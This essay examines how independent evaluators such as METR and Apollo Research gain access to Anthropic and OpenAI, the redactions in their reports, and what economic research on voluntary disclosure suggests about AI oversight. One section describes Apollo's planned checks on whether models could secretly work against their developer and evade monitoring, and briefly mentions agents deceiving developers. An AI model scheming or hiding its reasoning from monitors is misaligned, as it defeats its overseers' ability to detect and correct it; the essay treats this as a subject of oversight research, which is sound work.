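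METR disclosed that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that had little to do with its main conclusions, which is ordinary editorial caution. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This was a larger concession, because customers, journalists and rivals could put pressure on the weakest of the four companies only if they knew which one it was. One reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does.

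### METR's team inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on developers to slow down together. In it he committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept to its safety practices, report incidents, and assess both the finished models and how Anthropic trains them. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised something similar within days. Anthropic also signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with outside evaluators.

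Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work. The company said it was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic explained that some of the evidence about its safety is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, so it shows that evidence to evaluators and lets them tell the public what they conclude.

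EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees have desks, equipment, and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish what it finds, and Anthropic says it has no veto over the findings. But Anthropic can require METR to remove information in predefined categories of sensitive material, and Anthropic decides whether a passage belongs in one of them.

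An evaluator is better off when the categories of permitted redactions are fixed in advance than when a company has a general power to remove anything confidential. To remove an embarrassing sentence, Anthropic would have to claim that the sentence revealed, say, a training method, though nobody outside the company rules on that claim. The main safeguard is that METR, in its risk assessments, secures the right to tell readers when a company has removed something and whether the findings depend on it. METR had that right in both reports it published about Anthropic three weeks after the announcement.

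### A finding published without most of its evidence

The more important of those reports, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. If a company's models improve faster than expected, the company has less time to notice and prepare for new dangers.

METR began the work two months before Anthropic announced the embedded team. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mainly to analyse the data.

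Some of the data covered unreleased Anthropic models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access went beyond what METR had expected, although Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models and did not use them. It worked from the company's records and from what staff told it, so its conclusions depend on the quality of those records.

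METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions and tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the table, the withheld items included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much training methods are improving) and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

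Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Detailed evidence of why one company's research has sped up also shows others how to speed up theirs, so people who worry about a race between developers have good reason not to want it published. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its responsible scaling policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

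Experts could reasonably disagree about what the evidence meant. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what to make of it. METR's team was not unanimous about the final estimate. The public evidence didn't settle the matter either. METR's main analysis of test scores gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave 1.1 to 2.9. Another expert who saw the full evidence might have reached a different estimate, but the redactions prevent readers from making their own.

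Coverage of the finding also left out its caveats. AP (2026) wrote that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but didn't mention that the finding was limited to well-specified tasks.

Anthropic did not use its redaction rights to hide an awkward comparison. Its public report in August had described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa describes how METR compared this with the private version of the report, which was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Since the private figures were not public, a company that mainly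 wanted to protect its image would have had an obvious reason to redact the comparison.

On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Redactions had been much lighter a year earlier. After METR published its GPT-5 report in August 2025, its researcher Lucas Sato listed what was missing from the public version: some detail about a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report METR had given OpenAI. None of the missing material affected the conclusions.

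The difference probably has more to do with the kind of evaluation than with the two companies' characters. An evaluator that tests a model produces its own evidence and can describe most of it, while one that studies how a company does research depends on the company's evidence, much of which will be commercially valuable. Redactions are therefore likely to grow as evaluators get deeper access, even when the developer acts in good faith.

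### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on November 16, 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them, but argued that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

OpenAI falls short mostly in how it decides what an evaluator may see. METR's team at Anthropic has roughly the access of an internal risk team. OpenAI gives evaluators "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These can include model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. But an evaluator that may look only at what its agreed question requires is less likely to come across a problem that nobody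 had thought to ask about.

Apollo's question is whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developer and whether the company would notice. It will check four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to do this.
- Demanding tests do not bring the behaviour out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

For the first stage, Apollo gets selected models and checkpoints, the relevant training data, records of OpenAI's changes to the training, and the behaviour its monitors flagged.

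METR will study OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. METR will look for misbehaviour, including any that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. OpenAI selects the run and agrees what METR can access, and METR sets its own priorities within those limits. The two have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

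Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though it also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it should count less as outside scrutiny than a report written for the public.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI have the clearest rules on publication. Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, even if it is the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information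 from METR's November reports. OpenAI's wording is more protective because it explicitly rules out redacting a finding just for being unfavourable. The two may have similar effects in practice, since Anthropic also gave a legitimate reason for its redactions, and an unfavourable finding about a model in training will often involve confidential information.

Apollo has also agreed not to publish a claim made by OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that the team switched off a safety check for part of a training run, Apollo might look for confirmation in the training records. If OpenAI declines to attest to a claim, Apollo can report this and explain how it limits the conclusions.

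There are decent reasons for such a rule, since one employee's offhand remark may be wrong or out of date, and staff might talk more freely if they know it won't be published. But conversations are also where an outsider is most likely to hear about problems that nobody wrote down, and under the rule those problems can be published only if the company is willing to confirm them. Apollo's right to report a refusal helps, because OpenAI would have to weigh how bad a refusal would look against the embarrassment of confirming the problem. How much readers could infer from a refusal would depend on how precisely Apollo could describe what OpenAI had refused to confirm.

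### Who can end an arrangement

Evaluators have gained desks, data and some protection against censorship, but little assurance that their access will continue. In the four-company pilot, any participant could withdraw without giving a reason. Apollo's work at OpenAI lasts four months, and OpenAI calls the whole programme a first phase, so any further work would need new approval from the company.

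Anthropic promised METR's team ongoing access, but Amodei described the promise as unilateral, so the company can withdraw it. Soon after the pledge, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the resident examiners who work inside banks. The comparison fits the daily work quite well but misrepresents the balance of power, because bank examiners answer to a government regulator and a bank cannot remove them.

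A developer can also end part of an evaluation while the rest continues. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway through the study, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR was free to disclose this, so the public at least knows the question is open. Under the rules of the spring pilot, a company could have withdrawn entirely without leaving such a record.

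A subtler danger is that an evaluator softens its criticism to protect its access. METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and admitted that it set a high bar for challenging them during the pilot. The one clear test at Anthropic so far suggests that criticism need not end access. In May 2026 METR publicly rejected the reasoning in part of the company's risk report, and in August Anthropic opened its internal research data to METR. That is encouraging, but the criticism in May concerned the quality of an argument. No evaluator has yet published a finding that would force one of these companies to hold back a major model, which is when a company would be most tempted to end the arrangement.

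A government could remove that temptation by guaranteeing evaluators' access or paying for their work. Anthropic aims to produce a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.

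## Customers, insurers and the decision to disclose

A developer that can refuse evaluators may still let them in if customers would otherwise suspect it has something to hide. Economists predicted in the early 1980s how strong this pressure could be, and later researchers tested the prediction on American health plans and Los Angeles restaurants. Customers exerted some pressure in both cases, but less than predicted.

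### Why silence can count against a seller

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) models a salesman who knows things about a product that the buyer does not. The salesman may withhold facts but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer could check or because the law forbids false advertising. Sanford Grossman independently reached the same result that year.

Suppose that the quality of sellers' products is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If no seller discloses its quality, buyers expect the average, 0.5, and pay that to everyone. Any seller above 0.5 can then earn more by proving its quality, so all of them do. Buyers realise that the remaining sellers are between 0 and 0.5, so they now expect 0.25 from them. Sellers above 0.25 then disclose too, the expected quality of the rest falls to 0.125, and so on until only the worst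 seller has nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this process unravelling. By the end, buyers assume that a seller withholds information only when it is very unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

If AI worked like this, refusing an evaluation would damage a developer as much as failing one. Every developer except the least safe would therefore invite evaluators in and publish the results, without a law requiring it.

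Milgrom's result requires that communication costs nothing, that the seller knows its own quality, and that buyers know the seller has this information and can detect when it is withholding something. These conditions often don't hold for AI developers. In METR's pilot with four companies, any participant could have dropped out early without the public learning of it. A developer that never commissions a test for sabotage has no result to hide, and can truthfully say so. Brundage and colleagues also accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential, so a reader who sees a redaction may not be able to tell whether it hides a trade secret or bad news.

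### What happens when disclosure costs something

Unravelling stops early if proof costs money. The economist Boyan Jovanovic showed in 1982 that sellers above a threshold then disclose, while those below it stay silent. In the example above, the threshold is easy to calculate, and it is also easy to account for a second complication, buyers who aren't paying attention.

Let c be the cost of proving quality, measured on the same scale as quality. Let a be the share of buyers who notice whether a seller has offered proof. The other buyers pay the same amount either way. Let t be the threshold.

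Attentive buyers pay a disclosing seller its true quality, q. They pay a silent seller t/2, because silent sellers are spread evenly between 0 and t. Disclosure therefore raises a seller's revenue by a × (q − t/2), at a cost of c. For a seller exactly at the threshold, where q equals t, the gain and the cost are equal:

a × (t − t/2) = c, so t = 2c/a.

Since quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, t is also the share of sellers who stay silent. With a cost of 0.1, a fifth of sellers stay silent if all buyers notice, and four fifths stay silent if only a quarter of buyers notice. At the same cost, no seller gains by disclosing if a fifth of buyers or fewer notice.

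| Cost of disclosure | All buyers notice | Half notice | A quarter notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4% of sellers silent | 8% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 80% | All |

For an AI developer, c includes the evaluator's fee, the staff time spent helping, the delay to a launch and the risk of leaks. The fee is probably the smallest of these for a company the size of OpenAI. The embarrassment of a bad result is not part of c, because the economic model already treats it as low quality. The decision to disclose depends on how large c is relative to the difference between what an informed buyer would pay for the safest AI model and for the least safe one. If that difference is tiny, even a small c is large by comparison.

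The share a is the part of a developer's sales that goes to buyers who check for an independent evaluation and pay less, or go elsewhere, if they don't find one. A bank's purchasing department might do this, but someone who opens a chatbot to reword an email almost certainly won't. For a developer with nothing on sale, a is zero. Brundage and colleagues cite Safe Superintelligence Inc. as a developer that does not prioritise selling to businesses, or even releasing a product.

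This calculation overestimates disclosure in one respect, because it assumes that inattentive buyers ignore published results as well as missing ones. Suppose instead that all buyers understand a published result, but only half think about what a missing one means, while the rest assume that a silent seller is average. A silent seller then gets t/2 from the first half and 0.5 from the second, or t/4 + 1/4 on average. A seller at the threshold would get t by disclosing, which equals that amount when t is one third. A third of sellers would therefore stay silent even if disclosure were free.

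People in experiments behave rather like the buyers in this second version. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), some participants held private information and chose whether to reveal it to others. They tended to reveal it when it was favourable and withhold it when it was not. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. AI customers get little such feedback. They soon find out whether a model writes good code, but they may never learn whether a developer that published no outside tests had a dangerous model.

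### Health plans that stopped publishing their scores

In the 1990s, American health maintenance organisations (HMOs), insurance plans that restrict which doctors a patient may see, faced heavy criticism for poor care. In 1991 the National Committee for Quality Assurance, a nonprofit, began to inspect and accredit HMOs that applied voluntarily. *Competition and disclosure incentives* (Jin, 2005) used the committee's records to study which ones applied.

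The fee was $10,000, and preparing for the inspection cost another $20,000 to $90,000. By the end of 1998, 36 percent of plans had applied. They covered 69 percent of HMO patients, so the applicants were mostly the bigger plans. This fits the threshold model, since a large plan can spread the cost over more members. The pattern is mildly encouraging for AI, where a few large developers have most of the customers and could easily afford an evaluation.

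Jin also compared 3,020 counties over eight years, allowing for differences in costs, incomes, health risks and state regulation. In counties with more competing plans, at least one plan was more likely to have applied for accreditation, and the first application tended to come earlier. But a smaller share of the plans in those counties applied, and it was less likely that all of them had. Jin's explanation is that plans used accreditation to stand out from rivals that lacked it. Once a few plans are accredited, another can attract customers in some other way, such as by charging less. Jin warns that this is a correlation, because the same local conditions could affect both how many plans enter a market and how many disclose. If the explanation is right, though, competition for customers could lead a few AI developers to advertise their outside evaluations while many others never have one.

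Some sellers have another reason to keep quiet, even about good results. Jin describes an example from Paul Milgrom and John Roberts in which a cigarette maker whose product is less addictive than its rivals' may not want to advertise this, because doing so would remind smokers that cigarettes are addictive. Similarly, a developer that proves its model is less likely than others to help build a weapon would remind customers that AI models can help build weapons.

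Besides seeking accreditation, plans could disclose by publishing standard scores for their care, such as the share of heart attack patients who received a recommended drug. *Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO's Subsequent Public Disclosure...* (McCormick, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2002) reports that 161 of the 329 plans that published scores in 1997 stopped the following year. The odds of stopping were 3.6 times as high for plans in the bottom third for quality as for plans in the top third. A year later the ratio was 5.7, although that estimate is imprecise (plausible range 2.7 to 17.7).

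The cost of collecting the data does not explain most of these withdrawals, because just over half of the plans that stopped publishing still calculated their scores and sent them to the committee. They kept the scores from the public, as the second version of the model predicts when many buyers draw no conclusion from a missing score. McCormick and colleagues had no direct evidence of motive, but they suspected that executives feared another low score and expected little stigma from withholding it. Until shortly before the study came out, a plan could keep its scores private and still be fully eligible for accreditation.

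These withdrawals also made the average published score misleading. If the worst plans drop out each year, the average can rise while care stays the same or gets worse. A collection of AI evaluation reports could mislead in the same way if developers took part after good results and stayed away after bad ones. Evaluators could help readers guard against this by listing every evaluation they started, including those that never led to a report, but confidentiality agreements often prevent it.

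McCormick and colleagues concluded that voluntary reporting was ineffective and should become compulsory. Jung (2010), however, finds in *Incentives for Voluntary Disclosure of Quality Information in HMO Markets* that unravelling was an important reason why plans disclosed, though it remained incomplete. Jung's explanation is that a good plan might stay silent to avoid attracting sick people, who cost more to insure. If so, patients would sometimes have been wrong to treat silence as a sign of poor care.

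### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurant kitchens for years, but diners rarely saw the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens, and two months later the county began giving every inspected restaurant a card with a letter grade. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Some of the county's cities required restaurants to display the card, while in others owners could choose whether to display it until the city adopted the rule.

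Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspection scores and tax records for 13,544 restaurants before and after the change. Scores rose by 5.3 percent where restaurants had to display the card and by 3.9 percent where display was voluntary. Voluntary display seems to have worked nearly as well as compulsory display. But most of the cities that started with voluntary display made it compulsory within a year, and owners may have cleaned up because they expected this, so Jin and Leslie do not treat the result as strong evidence for or against unravelling.

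Their revenue figures show customers' behavior more directly. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene score did. Where display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7 percent at A-grade restaurants, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average one. It rose by only 0.7 percent at B-grade restaurants and fell by 1 percent at C-grade ones. Where display was voluntary, A-grade restaurants gained 3.3 percent, and the results for B and C grades were not statistically distinguishable from that. Diners rewarded clean kitchens much more reliably where dirty ones had to display their grades too. Jin and Leslie suggest that people misunderstood what a missing card meant, because news reports had stressed that display was compulsory without explaining that many cities left it to the owner.

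The cards also show the value of a standard format. Inspectors were already producing scores, but a letter in the window was quick to read and meant the same thing at every restaurant. In the research Jin reviewed, health plan members likewise responded to accreditation and overall ratings but not to detailed measures. A customer who opens an AI model's system card finds results from many separate tests, which are done differently for different models. The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose could eventually work more like a letter grade, though a high level would mean that the audit was thorough, not that it found the company safe.

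The most famous result of the restaurant study has not held up so well. Jin and Leslie found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20 percent, and cities and countries considering their own grading systems cited the figure widely. The original study had used hospital data only for 1995 to 1999. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader collected data for 1983 to 2009 in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced, and that admissions then fell across the region as the outbreak faded. When they applied the original method to southern counties that had not introduced grades, they got nearly the same "effect".

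Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply with the same title. They agreed that the fall in Los Angeles was not statistically significant compared with the rest of southern California, but suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, disputed this. The outbreak is the simpler explanation because it accounts for a fall in places that never issued a card, though spillovers are possible.

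Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, but their criticism still matters for the scores. Jin and Leslie had used the hospital data to rule out that inspectors had become more generous once a low grade could hurt a business. Without that evidence, it is harder to tell how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens. If customers begin to reward good results on AI evaluations, published results will probably improve, but someone would have to measure the harm separately to learn whether the models had become safer.

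### Buyers who can insist

A large buyer can refuse to deal with any seller that lacks a certificate. Several large employers, including Xerox, required or asked the health plans they contracted with to be accredited.

Manufacturers and public agencies have made similar use of ISO 9000, a family of standards for managing quality, and ISO 14001, a standard for managing a company's effects on the environment. Both are voluntary, and they spread through supply chains and international trade as suppliers found they needed a certificate to win or keep contracts. A single buyer that insists on a certificate can have the same effect as a high value of a, even if the supplier's other customers never ask for one. ISO 14001 is the closer parallel to AI safety, because pollution mostly harms people who are not the factory's customers. But its certificate covers a company's procedures, so a certified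 factory may still pollute more than an uncertified one, and a buyer who only needs the paperwork has little reason to check how much the factory pollutes.

Governments are the obvious customers to require audits of AI developers. Brundage and colleagues recommended in January 2026 that governments require audits before buying AI services, with particularly strong requirements in health and defence. They describe this as a middle course between doing nothing and regulating the whole industry. A purchasing rule could specify how deep the audit goes, which risks it covers and what accreditation the auditor needs, so a developer could not satisfy it with a few days of testing by an evaluator of its choice. However, some developers do not sell to governments, and those that do could submit only the product on offer while using a more capable model internally.

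Private companies might also insist on audits, because an audit would save each of them from doing its own investigation of a model. The law has not settled how much care a company must take when it uses advanced AI, so relying on a credible audit could also help a buyer show in court that it acted reasonably. Brundage and colleagues think that audited developers would gain an advantage over competitors, and that without audits a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost.

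These are arguments about what buyers should want. Brundage and colleagues include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the AI Underwriting Company, which all stand to gain from demand for outside assessment, yet they do not claim that this demand already exists. They call it "uncertain" how far insurers, investors and business customers will make up for the limits of government purchasing. They add that market discipline may have little effect on a young industry whose companies may be years from making a profit.

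### What insurers could add

An insurer has a stronger reason than most customers to find out how safe a model is, because it pays when something goes wrong. It also has experience using evidence about risk to set prices. If an insurer offered a hospital cheaper cover for running its software on an audited model, the hospital would prefer audited models even if none of its staff had ever read an evaluation. Developers that wanted hospitals as customers would then have to give auditors access to their models.

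But an insurer must first be willing to cover the risk. According to Brundage and colleagues, some insurers have moved to exclude harm from AI altogether because the risks of advanced AI are new, poorly understood and potentially very large, while others have begun to sell policies designed for it. A business that knows its policy excludes a chatbot's mistakes still has a reason to choose its chatbot carefully, or to buy special cover from an insurer who will ask questions about the chatbot.

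When an insurance policy is unclear about AI, the business assumes it is covered, the insurer hopes it isn't, and neither has much reason to ask for an evaluation until there is a claim. Insurers often need government approval to add an exclusion, and the largest insurers may be tempted to put off the decision. Brundage and colleagues therefore want governments to rule quickly on insurers' requests, "one way or the other". They also want public buyers to require explicit AI cover from the developers they deal with. Cyber insurance went through a similar period of uncertainty, which the American government eventually helped to end.

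Even with clear policies, insurance works best for AI accidents that happen fairly often and cost a limited amount, such as a customer service agent promising refunds it shouldn't. Insurers can learn from past claims and check whether audited models cause fewer of them. They have no claims history for a model that helps someone cause an epidemic. Brundage and colleagues likewise expect insurance to help mainly with the risks of deploying AI, and less with the fundamentally uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models.

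### Harms that fall on other people

Diners and patients had good reason to care about the quality that inspectors measured, because a dirty kitchen can make customers ill and a bad health plan fails its own members. Yet many didn't react when a seller stayed silent about quality, and only about a third of health plans applied for accreditation. Customers are likely to put even less pressure on AI developers to disclose, because much of the danger that AI evaluators study falls on people who have no dealings with the developer.

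In the threshold model, suppose that buyers care about only a fraction s of the safety that an evaluation measures, because the rest protects other people. Attentive buyers then pay s × q for a disclosing seller's product, and the threshold becomes 2c/(a × s). With a cost of 0.1 and all buyers attentive, a fifth of sellers stay silent if buyers care about all of the measured safety, as before. If buyers care about only a fifth of it, the threshold reaches 1 and no seller discloses. Informing buyers better would not help in this case, since they are all already attentive.

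Harms to the customer include faulty code, wrong medical information and theft of the customer's data held by the developer. A business will pay to avoid these harms, and will probably want some evidence that the developer prevents them. If the same model helps a stranger attack a power company, the power company and its users bear the loss. A customer may disapprove, but has little financial reason to pay more for a model that makes such an attack less likely, especially if the attacker could use a competitor's model instead.

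Customers and insurers have reason to ask about an AI system's safety when they would have to pay for the harm it causes, even if someone else is hurt. For example, a patient injured by a hospital's AI system may sue the hospital, so the hospital has good reason to ask whether the system is safe. Liability insurance extends this reason to the insurer, which pays for harm its client does to others. But both depend on a court being able to trace the harm to a company and on the company being able to pay. A large enough catastrophe would cost more than any policy covers and more than the developer is worth. The developer's shareholders would lose only their investment, so they too have less reason than the public to worry about the worst outcomes.

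Customer demand is likely to favour some evaluators over others. A business choosing a chatbot can directly use Artificial Analysis' index of refusals. Businesses also have some interest in METR's work on rogue deployments and Apollo Research's on scheming, since an agent that deceives its developer might deceive them as well. But few would pay for a four-month investigation of OpenAI's training runs, because the results would protect everyone else just as much.

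Unlike private customers, a government also answers to the people who would suffer from an attack or an epidemic. It could ask for evidence about dangers that matter little to its own use of the product, and require that an audit cover the whole company. A developer that wanted the contract would then have a commercial reason to accept the scrutiny that private customers are least likely to pay for.

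## Rivals, accidents and joint pledges

A developer deciding whether to let evaluators in also has to consider what its rivals are doing. Suppose an evaluation delays a launch by three weeks. Rivals that refuse evaluation can use those weeks to win customers, but if every developer accepts it, they all lose about the same amount of time and none gains much of an advantage. Refusing also looks worse as more rivals accept. If four out of five developers have outside evaluators, people will expect the fifth to explain why it doesn't.

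### How one developer's decision can bring in the rest

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how a small difference between people can decide whether a crowd riots. In his example, each of 100 people has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, and so on until everyone is rioting. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, only the first person would riot.

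The same reasoning applies to developers. Suppose accepting evaluation costs each of five developers 5 units. Each would also gain a private benefit from joining alone, such as sales to cautious customers. Every rival that has already joined adds 2 units to a developer's total benefit. A developer joins if its total benefit is greater than the cost.

| Developer | Private benefit | Rivals already in | Total benefit | Decision at a cost of 5 |
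|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 | Joins |
| B | 4 | 1 | 6 | Joins |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 | Joins |
| D | 0 | 3 | 6 | Joins |
| E | −4 | 4 | 4 | Refuses |

If A's private benefit is 4 instead of 6, A no longer joins. B, C, D and E were all waiting for someone else, so nobody joins, even though only A has changed. We therefore can't conclude from an industry with no evaluations that most developers are firmly against them, or from widespread evaluation that most developers wanted it.

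A joint pledge can start the process. With A's benefit at 4, A and B would each get only 4 by joining alone, but 6 by joining together. C and D would then follow. However, A would have to trust B, because A would lose out if it joined and B then broke its promise.

An accident can have the same effect without any agreement. Suppose a frightening accident makes reassurance more valuable and adds 2 to every developer's private benefit. A and B now have 6 each, so both join without waiting for anyone. C and D follow. E has a private benefit of −2, but because four rivals have already joined, it gets 6 and joins too.

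The assumption that each adopter makes joining more attractive may be wrong. Among the American health plans that Jin studied, accreditation seemed to lose some of its appeal once competitors had it. The model also treats joining as all or nothing. E gains 4 from joining in the original example, so it would accept a weaker evaluation that cost 3 if outsiders couldn't tell the difference. The other four would prefer the weaker evaluation too. Pressure from rivals can therefore spread a practice that looks like independent evaluation but involves little scrutiny.

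### When one company's accident hurts its rivals

Companies in the same industry often share a reputation, because outsiders can't easily tell the careful ones from the careless ones. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) measured how much this shared reputation costs companies. They studied 735 companies with chemical operations between 1980 and 2000, and 92 industrial accidents that injured or killed someone. After each accident, they compared the other companies' share prices over five days with the prices they would normally have expected.

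In December 1984, partway through this period, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people in the worst industrial accident on record. Before Bhopal, an average accident reduced the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent, compared with about 1.1 percent in the five years afterwards. Companies that had accidents typically lost about 1.4 percent over the whole period, so after Bhopal their rivals lost nearly as much.

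AI developers probably share a reputation, since few members of the public could explain how companies' safety practices differ. A careful developer therefore has reason to want its rivals evaluated. But a rival that refuses evaluation still benefits when the others have fewer accidents, so a shared reputation also gives companies a reason to leave the work to others. The American nuclear and chemical industries both faced this problem and dealt with it very differently.

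### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In 1979 a reactor core partly melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The utilities that ran America's nuclear plants responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect every plant. Its founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", and *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), a history of how the industry changed, takes its title from that remark.

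INPO's inspection teams include experienced staff from other utilities. In 2011 it was inspecting 104 reactors, run by 26 utilities, every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Slides by James Ellis, a former head of INPO, show that it gives plants numerical grades. After a poor result, INPO may take the matter up with the company's board, executives may lose their jobs, and the plant may even shut down, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The grade also affects the price of insurance. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and the industry gave it more authority after a review by senior executives.

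The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill presented INPO as a model for oil companies. The commission, quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, said nuclear plants had become more efficient and had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, partly because of INPO. INPO's contribution is hard to measure because practically every nuclear utility belonged, so researchers have no group of non-members for comparison, and because the government regulated the same plants throughout.

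It also helped that INPO dealt with few companies and that regulation limited the competition between them. INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, emphasises insurance instead. Under American law the utilities effectively insured one another against a major accident, and it would have been nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO.

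The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its reports confidential and was able to influence nuclear plants without public pressure. An AI evaluator with a worrying finding has much less backing than INPO had, so the right to publish matters more.

### Chemical companies after Bhopal

The chemical industry's main American trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 in response to Bhopal. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Every member had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. For example, members had to keep reducing waste, but each company decided by how much.

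Each company also assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check it. By 2000 the association had not expelled anyone for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason, since it restricts how far competitors can act together to punish another company.

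King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used emissions records from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted emissions by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, perhaps because they needed the programme's good reputation more. Members then cut their pollution more slowly than non-members. This difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so the evidence that membership failed to speed up improvement is stronger than the evidence that it slowed improvement.

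Later research found mixed effects. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used records up to 2001 and tried to correct for companies having chosen to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69 percent reduction. A second method put the benefit at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

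Both results could be right. An explosion makes the news and damages every chemical company's reputation, while a steady release of fumes often goes unnoticed, so members may have worked harder to prevent explosions. If AI developers respond to the same incentives, a joint pledge would do more to prevent embarrassing incidents than to reduce dangers that outsiders can't see.

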